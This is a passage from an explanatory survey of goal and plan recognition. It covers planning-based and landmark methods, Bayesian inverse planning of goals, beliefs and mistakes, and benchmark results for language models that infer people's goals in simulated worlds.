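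An ordinary planning program can find both costs. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the description of the world for each observed action. Performing the action sets its marker, but only if the previous marker is already set. The program then plans for each candidate goal twice, once requiring the last marker to be set and once requiring it not to be, so twenty candidate goals produce forty planning problems.

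Comparing c(G, O) with the cost of the best plan overall would discard information. Ramírez and Geffner imagine someone on a grid who can move only horizontally or vertically and whose first move is up. One possible destination is straight ahead, and two others are ahead but off to the left and right. Moving up is part of a shortest route to all three, so it adds no cost for any of them. But avoiding that move would add two steps to the route to the middle destination and none to the others, which the person could reach just as quickly by starting sideways. The cost with the move minus the cost without it is therefore −2 for the middle destination and 0 for each of the others. At β = 1 and with equal priors, this gives the middle destination a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

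In another example, someone crosses a grid towards one of six destinations, A to F, by a route that is not the shortest to any of them. The 2009 method would have rejected all six. The newer method favours A, B and C up to the third step, C and D after the seventh, and only E, the true destination, after the eleventh.

The method compares only the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions with the most efficient plan that doesn't, which can distort the likelihoods. Suppose a goal has four equally efficient plans and only one includes the observed actions. A person who chose among them at random would perform those actions a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half because the two plans it compares are equally efficient.

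Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, the recogniser had to work out which of 20 words someone was spelling with lettered blocks. Using exact costs and half of the actions, it narrowed the list to an average of 2.2 top candidates, which always included the right word. This took about 24 minutes per problem. A program that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds but included the right word only 54% of the time.

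### Checking for landmarks

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes a faster method that avoids most of this planning by using landmarks, which are actions or conditions that every plan for a goal must include. Someone who wants to give a talk with slides might write new ones or reuse old ones, but must have a slide file at some point. The method finds the landmarks for each candidate goal once at the start, then checks how many the person has reached. It also counts unobserved landmarks that must have come before an observed one.

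The main score treats a goal as a set of conditions and averages the progress made on each:

$$\text{score}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \frac{\text{landmarks of } g \text{ reached}}{\text{landmarks of } g}$$

In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The observer sees them take E off A and put it on D. For RED, R must have nothing on top of it (1 of 1 landmarks reached), E must be on D (3 of 3), R must be on E (1 of 3), and D must be on the table (1 of 3). RED's score is the average of these four fractions, 0.67. SAD scores 0.58 and BED 0.54, so the method correctly picks RED.

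But the two observed moves do not favour RED over BED, since both words end in ED and need both moves. RED is ahead because R was already uncovered and on the table at the start. SAD comes second even though the last move was a step away from it. SAD needs A on top of D, so the person would have to take E off again. The score cannot reflect this because it never goes down. The cost method instead gives RED and BED a likelihood of 1 each, because every plan for either word includes both moves. It gives SAD a likelihood of 0.12 at β = 1, because the detour adds two moves. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.47 for RED, 0.47 for BED and 0.06 for SAD, which better reflects the evidence from the moves.

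Pereira and colleagues also tried giving more weight to landmarks that fewer candidate goals share. This increases RED's lead but leaves SAD ahead of BED. When one goal lies on the way to another, both scores tend to favour the first until the person has passed it, even if they are heading for the second.

Despite these faults, the method did well in tests on 15 kinds of problem. It never took more than about 0.7 seconds, while the 2010 cost method took up to 20 minutes. It was usually at least as accurate as the cost method if it could return every goal that scored close to the best one, but it lost this advantage on most kinds of problem when given 30% of the actions or fewer.

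In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) used the landmark method as a benchmark for language models. In block problems with about 20 candidate words, the method was given an average of 1.8 actions and included the right word among its top candidates 44% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing the same number of words at random. It included the right word 63% of the time when given half of the actions, and 100% of the time when given all of them.

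The actors in these benchmarks were mostly planning programs. Some of their plans were inefficient, but every actor pursued a goal from the list in a world that worked as described. The results are therefore good evidence that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence that they would work on people.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods choose from a fixed list of plans or goals. Kautz's program cannot recognise a plan that is missing from its library, and Ramírez and Geffner's method divides all the probability among the goals it is given. According to *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988), developers of early systems typically also assumed that everyone shared the same valid and complete knowledge of how to do things.

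A recogniser that considers only a closed list of goals can assign high probability to one that explains the actions poorly. Suppose the only goals on the list are making slides and writing a report, and a user's clicks make little sense for either. If the goal is slides, the lowest-cost plan that includes the clicks costs 10 more than the lowest-cost plan without them. If the goal is a report, the difference is 13. At β = 1, the likelihoods are about 0.00005 for slides and 0.000002 for a report. With equal priors, the posterior for slides is 0.95, even though neither goal explains the clicks.

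Masters and Sardina address this problem in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019). They measure how far the observed behaviour is from the best way of reaching any candidate goal, and make the probabilities more even when the behaviour is far from optimal for all of them. The effect is similar to lowering β. At β = 0.1, the posterior for slides in the example would be 0.56.

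That is more reasonable, but it still divides all the probability between slides and a report. A developer could add "something else" as a third candidate, much as Kautz suggests adding an activity called Error to account for actions that fit no plan. If "something else" has a prior of 10% and gives the clicks a probability of 0.1%, its posterior is 82%. The 0.1% is hard to justify, because nobody knows how people behave when pursuing a goal the developer has not thought of.

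The methods also need an accurate model of the world. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the effect of every action is certain and that both the person and the observer know the exact starting state. If a user retypes everything by hand because they don't know that the slide program can import text, such a recogniser will misread them, just as it would the person who walked to the closed cafe. Later methods can handle uncertainty about the state of the world, but they are slower. Pereira and Meneguzzi have adapted landmarks to incomplete descriptions of actions. A system that also has to infer what the user believes needs a richer model of the person.

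People often pursue several goals at once. The cost method can recognise a combination of goals, and the planning program will work out how the steps fit together, but only if the combination is on the list. Ten basic goals can form 1,023 combinations. Kautz's program can find unlisted combinations by dividing the actions among several activities, but it then has many more explanations to consider. People also change their minds, and then their earlier actions point to a goal they no longer have. Lumière gives older actions less weight, which helps with this but makes long plans harder to recognise, because the early steps have little weight by the time the later ones are observed.

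### From a goal to a preference

Even if a recogniser correctly infers that the user is making slides, it has not shown that the user likes slides, or even short text. They may be making slides because their manager told them to. The volunteers in the Lumière study were likewise working on tasks the experimenters had given them. An expert who recognised every goal would have reconstructed the experimenters' list of tasks but learned little about what the volunteers themselves wanted to do with a spreadsheet.

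A goal can also be a means to another goal. The slides are for a talk, the talk may be for a promotion, and the promotion may be for the money. Kautz's library stops at activities that are not part of any other activity, though he concedes that "stay alive" may be the only one that truly qualifies. How many of these goals an assistant needs to infer depends on its task. To format the slides, it only needs to infer that the user is making slides, but to suggest sending a short video instead, it would have to infer what the talk is supposed to achieve.

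A person's plan may also be a compromise. Someone who would rather hand out a well-written report may make slides because the talk is tomorrow and slides are quicker. The cost method can recognise the goal, but not what the person would have chosen with another week. To find that out, an observer would have to see them choose under different deadlines, or ask. The method also takes some preferences as given. In their tests, Ramírez and Geffner set the cost of every action to 1, which assumes that people care only about the number of steps. A user who enjoys writing and hates copying and pasting has different costs, and a recogniser needs those costs to interpret the user's detours.

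Some assistance systems, such as the one in Hui and Boutilier's *Who's Asking For Help?*, treat what a user needs and how the user prefers to interact as separate uncertainties. Someone may need help with a chart and still not want a program to interrupt them. In Lumière, users set this preference directly, with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more".

A recognised goal can still help with learning preferences, since it offers another explanation for why the user chose the long draft. But it doesn't show the user's own taste. One user may make slides because they think in bullet points, and another because the conference requires them. Both would want the same help this week, but if the assistant records that both prefer bullet points, it will be wrong about the second user when that user next asks for a letter.

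## How does inverse planning infer goals, beliefs and planning mistakes together?

An observer has to infer a goal and a mistaken belief together to understand the user who retypes bullet points because they don't know the slide program can import them.

People make such inferences all the time. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone else, and some of them model it as inverse planning. In these models, the observer works out how a person with certain goals and beliefs would plan, then infers which goals and beliefs would have led to what the person did.

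### Running a planner backwards

Inverse planning starts with a forward model of how actions come about. A person has a goal g and beliefs b, forms a plan p, and takes actions a. If goals and beliefs are independent, the model multiplies four probabilities:

$$P(g, b, p, a) = P(g)\,P(b)\,P(p \mid g, b)\,P(a \mid p)$$

P(g) is how common the goal is, and P(b) is how common the beliefs are. P(p | g, b) describes how the person plans, given that goal and those beliefs. The plan has to suit the world as the person believes it to be, so someone who has never heard of the import function will plan to retype. P(a | p) allows for slips, such as clicking on the wrong menu.

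The observer sees only the actions. Bayes' rule reverses the model, adding up all the plans the person might have had:

$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(g)\,P(b) \sum_{p} P(p \mid g, b)\,P(a \mid p)$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all goals and beliefs gives the posterior. Many versions calculate the value of each action to someone with goal g and beliefs b, and use the Boltzmann formula in place of the sum, without representing the plan separately.

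In the retyping example, suppose that half of users in this position are making slides and half are writing a report, and that 30% do not know about the import function. These numbers are again invented.

| Goal | Knows about importing? | Prior | Likelihood of retyping | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | Yes | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Slides | No | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Report | Yes | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
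| Report | No | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The probability of slides rises from 0.50 to 0.58, and the probability that the user does not know about importing rises from 0.30 to 0.63. An observer who assumed everyone knew about importing would put the probability of slides at 0.20.

### Aliens in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Sixteen volunteers watched dots move through simple mazes. The experimenters told them that the dots were intelligent aliens heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each destination was. The model assumed that aliens prefer short routes and choose each step by the Boltzmann formula.

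Some mazes had a wall with a gap. If an alien walked round the wall when the gap offered a shorter way to B, volunteers thought B was less likely to be its goal. The same steps were no evidence against B if the wall had no gap, and the volunteers' ratings reflected this. The model reproduces the pattern because it compares what the alien did with what the alien could have done.

Baker and colleagues compared three priors over goals and a simple rule based only on the last move. The first prior gave each alien one fixed goal, the second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed one stop before the final goal. In a second experiment, volunteers saw a whole path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier moment. In a third, they saw up to four complete paths and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation of each model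 with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths pointed clearly at one destination. It failed when the latest steps fitted both A and B but the alien had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap. In those cases, volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about equal probability.

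No single prior was best throughout. The third experiment included aliens that kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, and only the model with stops could learn from this. Such a model could explain any detour by adding a stop where the alien turned, but Bayes' rule limits this because each possible stop has a low prior. Suppose an alien in the 136-square maze has a 10% chance of planning a stop, equally likely to be in any square, and a 5% chance of passing through a particular square if it plans no stop. The odds of a stop in that square, against no stop at all, are 0.016 after one path through it, 0.33 after two and 6.5 after three. The volunteers also became more confident in a stop as they saw more of these paths.

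### A walk past the lunch truck

The aliens always knew where everything was, but Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended inverse planning to people's beliefs. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch and can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, sees a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus but isn't there that day. Although the Mexican truck never appeared on the screen, volunteers judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

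The model explains this by adding what the student sees. Let S be the situation, O what he sees, B₀ and B₁ his beliefs before and after seeing it, D his desires (how much he values each truck) and A his action. For a single step,

$$P(B_0, B_1, D, O, S \mid A) \propto P(B_0, D, S)\,P(O \mid S)\,P(B_1 \mid O, B_0)\,P(A \mid B_1, D)$$

The first factor is the prior. The second is a model of his perception, in which he sees whatever is in his line of sight. The third updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, so he stops believing that the Mexican truck is there when he sees the Lebanese one. The fourth is the Boltzmann formula, applied to the value of each truck minus a penalty for walking to it. The full model repeats the calculation for every step.

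Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together because they can substitute for each other. Let q be the probability the student gives to finding the Mexican truck, V_M and V_K the values of Mexican and Korean food to him, and c the cost of the extra walking. The detour is worthwhile if

$$q\,(V_M - V_K) > c$$

If c is 2, he may be fairly sure of finding the truck (q = 0.8) and like Mexican food only a little more (by 3), or he may doubt that it is there (q = 0.3) and like Mexican food much more (by 8). The left side is 2.4 in both cases. An observer cannot tell which is true from the detour alone, so the observer's conclusion depends partly on the prior.

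In a second experiment, volunteers knew which food the walker preferred but could not see the food carts. They had to infer the carts' locations from the walker's path. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with one in which the walker knows everything from the start, one in which walking takes no effort, and one that links movements directly to judgements without representing a mind. The table again gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

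| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at predicting people's judgements about desires, as one would expect if people infer beliefs and desires together. The evidence from judgements about beliefs is weaker, since the movement-cue model matched them about as well as the full model did. But the cue model needed separate tuning for each experiment, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters.

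### Matching observers and being right

These correlations measure how closely a model agrees with human observers, who can be wrong. They do not show that inverse planning correctly infers what a person wants, because the aliens were dots following paths the experimenters designed, and there was no real student whose taste in food anyone could check.

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish models of how people decide from models of how people interpret the decisions of others. The second kind can help a robot's designers predict how bystanders will interpret its movements. To learn a user's preferences, a developer has to invert an accurate model of how that user decides.

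The two kinds of model differ when observers think people are more rational than they are. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may well be efficient at walking towards food, so observers who expect this will usually be right. But observers may expect the same efficiency in choices that people make badly, such as those involving money and risk. The food-truck experiment could not test this, because the analysis left out the five scenarios, out of 78, in which the walker's behaviour did not fit a rational agent.

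### Planning only part of the way

The models so far allow for slips but not for bad plans. The Boltzmann formula scores every step against the best complete plan, so it treats ten steps in the wrong direction as ten separate slips. If each slip had a 10% chance, all ten would have a chance of one in ten billion, whereas a single short-sighted plan with a 10% chance could account for all of them.

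Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore modelled people who look only part of the way ahead. Their planner explores possible future states one after another and tends to pick the most promising:

$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here c(s) is the cost of reaching state s, h(s) is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal, and τ controls how erratic the search is. The search ends when it finds the goal or has explored a randomly chosen number of states, 38 on average in the main tests. The person then follows this partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. If h(s) ignores locked doors, the plan can lead the person to a locked door before they have the key.

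To infer a goal, the program keeps a set of guesses, called particles, each containing a candidate goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When it observes a new action, the program extends only the plans that have run out, then gives less weight to particles whose plans do not fit what happened. A goal's probability is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the program copies them and drops those with little weight. It can also bring back a goal it dropped, or revise a plan from around the point where the plan stopped matching the person's actions.

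Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on a puzzle in which a player collects keys to reach one of three gems. After three quarters of the player's path, the program ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. A standard Bayesian form of IRL did so 33% of the time, no better than guessing, because it could not finish calculating values for so many states. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, the standard method was more accurate, at 92% compared with 67%. A version of the cost-comparison method was more accurate on efficient paths through the gem puzzle, but it could take up to 30 times as long as the particle method and could not handle plans that had irreversibly failed.

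Most of these paths came from planning programs, but the team also recorded five people. The particle method ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases for the gem puzzle and 73% for a word puzzle with lettered blocks. The pilot was small, but unlike the correlations with observers, it measured whether the method identified people's actual goals.

### Unlocking the wrong door

A failed plan can be strong evidence of the goal it was meant to achieve. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed volunteers a version of the gem puzzle in which each key works only once. Instead of collecting two other keys, a player uses a key to open the first door on the way to a red gem, and then gets stuck at the second door. The player can still reach a yellow gem, which needs no keys.

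Once the player has opened the first door, no plan can reach the red gem. Most people would still say that the player wanted it, because a player who wanted the yellow gem would have had little reason to open that door. An observer who considers only successful plans would have to rule out the red gem as the goal. The calculation below uses invented numbers, leaves out the third gem, and assumes that 40% of players look only a few steps ahead.

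| | Red gem | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood that a careful planner opens the door | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood that a short-sighted planner opens the door | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Posterior if all players are careful | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Posterior if 40% are short-sighted | 0.87 | 0.13 |

If the observer allows for both kinds of player, the likelihood of opening the door is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.332 for someone who wants the red gem, against 0.05 for someone who wants the yellow one. The observer can also infer, with probability 0.84, that the player wants the red gem and failed to plan ahead. A helper who infers only the goal might assume that the player can manage alone, but one who also infers the mistake can offer another key.

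The volunteers identified the red gem as soon as the player opened the first door. Alanqary and colleagues' model, which allows for limited planning, did the same. The standard Boltzmann model instead lowered the red gem's probability at that moment and raised the yellow gem's.

### Slips, misspellings and temptation

Alanqary and colleagues also modelled mistakes in which people slip, such as by dropping a block in the wrong place, or briefly confuse their goal with a similar one. In the word puzzle, a player trying to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer" and later corrects it. Volunteers recognised the intended word before the correction, while the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The inferences of the model that included all the relevant kinds of mistake correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the gem puzzle and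 0.86 in the word puzzle.

It was not the best model in every comparison. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on slips in the gem puzzle, and the Boltzmann model did well on bad plans in the word puzzle, perhaps because players undid them within a move or two. People do not seem to need a clear idea of the mistake to infer the goal. When asked directly, volunteers noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word puzzle, and they often could not describe the slips accurately.

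Someone can also see the whole route ahead and still fail to stick to it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) combines false beliefs with hyperbolic discounting, the kind of impatience in the gym example. In one scenario, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. Beth, who has similar tastes, gets to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

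For example, suppose donuts give a reward of 10 immediately and −4 one step later, while the cafe's food gives a reward of 20 one step after arrival. Let k = 1, so a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + d. The donut shop is four steps from the start, and the cafe is six.

$$\text{at the start: } \frac{10}{5} - \frac{4}{6} = 1.3 \text{ (donuts)}, \qquad \frac{20}{8} = 2.5 \text{ (cafe)}$$

$$\text{at the shop: } 10 - \frac{4}{2} = 8 \text{ (donuts)}, \qquad \frac{20}{4} = 5 \text{ (cafe)}$$

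Alice sets out for the cafe because she expects to feel the same way when she passes the shop. Evans and colleagues call this kind of planner Naive. Beth, a Sophisticated planner, foresees that her feelings will change. At the start, an eight-step route to the cafe is worth 20/10 = 2 to her. That is more than the donuts are worth, but less than the direct route would be worth if she could trust herself to walk past the shop.

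Evans and colleagues' program calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and planner types, given the person's choices. In one test, someone ate at a donut shop twice and took the long way to the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 volunteers, 54% judged that the person preferred the cafe. That is too close to an even split to show that people agree with the program's inference, but it suggests that many of them do not simply count choices.

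A separate group of 120 volunteers, who had already seen evidence that the person preferred the cafe, rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Other volunteers, who had no such evidence and did not know what the person believed, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, Alice might not have known that a nearer donut shop was open, or Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation fits the routes only if the values of the cafe and the donuts fall within a narrow range.

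Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard, reasoning that people are good at reading each other in simple, familiar situations. They called finding a better standard a priority for later work.

### How far ahead people look

How far a person plans ahead can change from moment to moment. A pedestrian may think about the whole crossing while the road is empty and only about the next step when a car is close. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds this changing foresight to IRL, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

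Their method learns one reward function and several policies that pursue that reward but plan different distances ahead. The policies planned 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead in the crossing task, and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead in the highway task. Each policy adds up the rewards within its window and uses a learned estimate of the rewards beyond it. Another network learns to mix the policies in each situation to best predict what people did.

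The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the action the person took in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary helped in both tasks, and the comparison with fixed foresight suggests that having more policies was not the only reason. Direct imitation still predicted individual actions best. But when the researchers let the models act on their own, the model with variable foresight had success rates slightly closer to people's than direct imitation did.

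The evidence that variable foresight improves the inferred reward is weaker. The new reward function correlated with the standard one at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task, not far below the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. The new planner therefore improved the predicted actions more than the estimate of what people wanted. Both methods sensibly separated what people wanted from what they did. Across ten combinations of position on the road and distance from cars, the rewards always favoured moving forward over waiting, even though people waited more often than they moved forward in six of the ten.

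It is also unclear whether the inferred distance matches how far ahead people were really looking. More anxious people had less variable foresight in the crossing task, but this link was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for performance. On the highway task, the measure of how foresight changed near other vehicles varied considerably between training runs. The researchers suggest putting people under time pressure, which should shorten the inferred distance if the measure is valid.

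### Cost, priors and missing goals

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because each hypothesis about a person needs its own plan. In the food-cart experiment, the model needed plans for 24 possible arrangements of open and closed carts, and for each set of beliefs the walker might have started with. The particle method reduces computation by extending plans only when needed. On a test with 20 possible cyberattacks and about 10³⁰ states, it averaged 28 seconds per step, against 1,069 for standard Bayesian IRL. More realistic planners can increase the computation again. A model with variable foresight took about four times as much computing time per training round as the standard method.

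The results also depend on priors that the person's behaviour may not determine. In the alien experiments, the model fit best with a 25% chance of the alien changing its goal at each step when people judged its current goal, and a 65% chance when they judged an earlier one, although the mazes were the same. In the donut example, the probability that the person prefers the cafe rises above 0.59 if we assume from the start that people rarely act at random. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so a richer model of mistakes needs assumptions about which mistakes are common.

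Allowing for mistakes also makes it easier to overlook a goal missing from the list. All of these goal-inference experiments used a short list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's goals have no such limit. Suppose the player who opened the first door only wanted to see what was behind it. If the list contained only gems, the inference would be that the player wanted the red one and planned badly. Now suppose the list also included curiosity, with a prior of 5% and the rest split equally between the gems, and that a curious player had a 90% chance of opening the door. The posterior for curiosity would then be 20%, and it would rise further if the player looked around and left without trying the second door.

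A model that allows for no mistakes would at least assign the player's behaviour a low probability, which might alert a developer that something was missing. The more kinds of mistake a model allows, the more easily it can explain any behaviour as a failed attempt at a goal it already includes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest generating goals from a grammar, which could combine simple goals into an unlimited number of complex ones. Developers can also have a language model propose goals for each situation, though it too may leave out the true one.

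## How well do current AI models infer a person's plan?

Language models are trained on text about activities such as cooking, office work and delivery rounds, so they can guess what someone is doing without a hand-written library of plans. Researchers have tested these guesses mainly in simulated worlds, where they know the right answer.

### Asking a language model directly

Gusmão and colleagues tested four language models on the same problems as the landmark method, which counts the steps that every plan for a goal must include. Each prompt contained the rules of a small world, its starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actor's actions. The model had to give each goal a probability and name the most probable one, or all of them if several tied. An answer was correct if it included the right goal. Some problems involved stacking blocks into words. Others took place on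 a campus with two possible goals, in a delivery network of drivers and trucks, or at a dock where robots followed plans of about 50 actions.

The table gives averages over all the problems, first with a tenth of the actions visible and then with all of them.

| | Correct (10%) | Goals named | Precision | Correct (100%) | Goals named | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 1.3 | 39.4% | 98.8% | 1.2 | 89.1% |
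| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 4.9 | 27.6% | 96.9% | 1.3 | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 14.9% | 78.5% | 1.3 | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 16.4% | 44.8% | 1.8 | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 0.1 | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.3 | 23.9% |

Precision penalises answers that name many goals. An answer that names k goals scores 1/k if the right one is among them and 0 otherwise, which is the recogniser's chance of being right if it picked one of those goals at random. After seeing a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS named the right goal more often than the landmark method did, but it named almost four times as many goals and its precision was lower. GPT-4o was correct on all 15 campus problems after seeing a single action, because it named both possible goals in 14 of them.

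A model's accuracy can fall even as its answers become more precise. When GPT-5.4 was given a tenth of the actions, its answers included the right goal in 47% of problems. With three tenths, that fell to 37%, but it also listed fewer goals (an average of 2.0, down from 4.6), and its precision rose from 15% to 22%.

GPT-4o's accuracy was about the same with a tenth of the actions as with all of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on background knowledge and failed to take in the evidence. This is slightly too strong, because GPT-4o did use some of the evidence in the block problems, though far less than the landmark method did. As it saw more actions, it cut its answers from 5.3 goals to 2.0, while its accuracy fell only from 44% to 41%. If it had dropped goals at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 16%. GPT-4o showed no sign of using the evidence in the dock problems,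 where its precision fell from 16% to 13%.

The models' explanations give some idea of what went wrong. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. One was that none of the candidate goals included a certain block, although several did. GPT-OSS more often worked out how the blocks would be arranged after the observed actions and counted how many conditions of each goal were already true. GPT-5.4 identified missing steps and reasoned about them, but it could lose track of the arrangement. In one problem it was given every action and still got the final stack of ten blocks wrong.

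How much a model reasons before answering may matter more here than how much it knows. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that did not reason first had to assign probabilities to the goals without any analysis. GPT-OSS wrote about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem. GPT-4o wrote about 900 and GPT-5.4 about 1,200, which leaves little room for anything beyond the probabilities and the explanation. Qwen wrote even more than GPT-OSS but often returned no answer, so lengthy reasoning is not enough. The prompt also did not say that actions could be missing. Some models mistook the gaps for rule violations, and Qwen sometimes declared the sequence impossible.

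GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model when the researchers ran these tests, but stronger models have come out since. Those models would probably do better than the table shows, especially if they reasoned before scoring the goals.

### Letting a program weigh the evidence

Bayes' rule combines evidence reliably if someone supplies the hypotheses and the likelihoods. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to list 20 hypotheses about what a person likes. The model then estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis, and an ordinary program uses these estimates to do the Bayes' rule calculation.

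The main test resembles the walk past the lunch truck. Someone starts where they can see only a Chinese restaurant, heads for a Japanese one, finds it closed and comes back to eat Chinese food. With GPT-4o as its language model, the combined method assigned a 48% probability to the hypothesis that this person likes Japanese food best and Mexican food least. GPT-4o alone, given the same list of hypotheses, assigned it 1%. Two more elaborate prompting methods made GPT-4o more confident that the person preferred Chinese food, which they ended up eating. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the combined method lowered the probability of the Japanese-first hypothesis to 0.3%.

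Gelpí and colleagues repeated the exercise with seven language models and ten different walks. The combined method's probabilities correlated with an exact Bayesian solution for all seven models, but the models' unaided answers did not correlate significantly with it for any. When the models had to do the last step of Bayes' rule themselves, only the three most capable still tracked the exact solution. The smaller models could estimate useful likelihoods but could not multiply and normalise them.

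In a more everyday example, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose four meals. Alice picks Thai food once and eats something else the other three times because of where she is, what is available or an illness. The combined method gave a 37% probability to Alice's real favourites, Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o alone gave them 5%, and gave 62% to a liking for plain or comfort food. The combined method did better because it estimates how likely each meal would be in that situation, and even someone who loves Thai food will eat at the only restaurant in a small town. But this is a single scenario, and Alice is another language model.

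In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash uses a written description and a series of pictures to write a program that sets out the possible goals and beliefs and the effects of each action. An inverse-planning engine then works out how probable each goal and belief is. On the original food-truck walks, the results correlated with people's judgements at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. Gemini did much worse when it was given the same program and had to draw the conclusions itself, with correlations of 0.03 for beliefs and 0.19 for desires.

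The engine helps less when the model is stronger. On the food trucks, the judgments of OpenAI's o3, working alone, had correlations of only 0.52 and 0.45 with observers' judgments. But in five versions of the puzzle with keys and gems, o3 did slightly better than the combined system on two and about as well on two others. It did worse on the fifth, in which a key could open every door of its colour. People and the combined system both changed their inferences when given this rule, but o3 often answered as if each key still worked only once. Newer reasoning models may not make this mistake, but Ying and colleagues did not have them to test. Their correlations, like Baker and colleagues', measure only agreement with observers.

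### Questions with right answers

MMToM-QA, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues released in 2024, contains 600 questions about people looking for things in a simulated apartment. Half are about the person's goals and half are about their beliefs. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. On goal questions where the person had learned something new along the way, GPT-4 was right 2.7% of the time, so it made the same mistake almost every time. Gelpí and colleagues' method raised this to 80%, but it scored only 47% when the person had a false belief.

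Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, concentrate on the likelihoods. Large language models know a lot about the world but not how people move around this simulator, and training the largest ones is expensive. The researchers therefore train a small model on 1,000 simulated videos with labelled goals and beliefs, and use the change in its predictions to correct the large one:

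$$P(\text{action}) \propto P_{\text{large}}(\text{action}) \times \frac{P_{\text{small, trained}}(\text{action})}{P_{\text{small, untrained}}(\text{action})}$$

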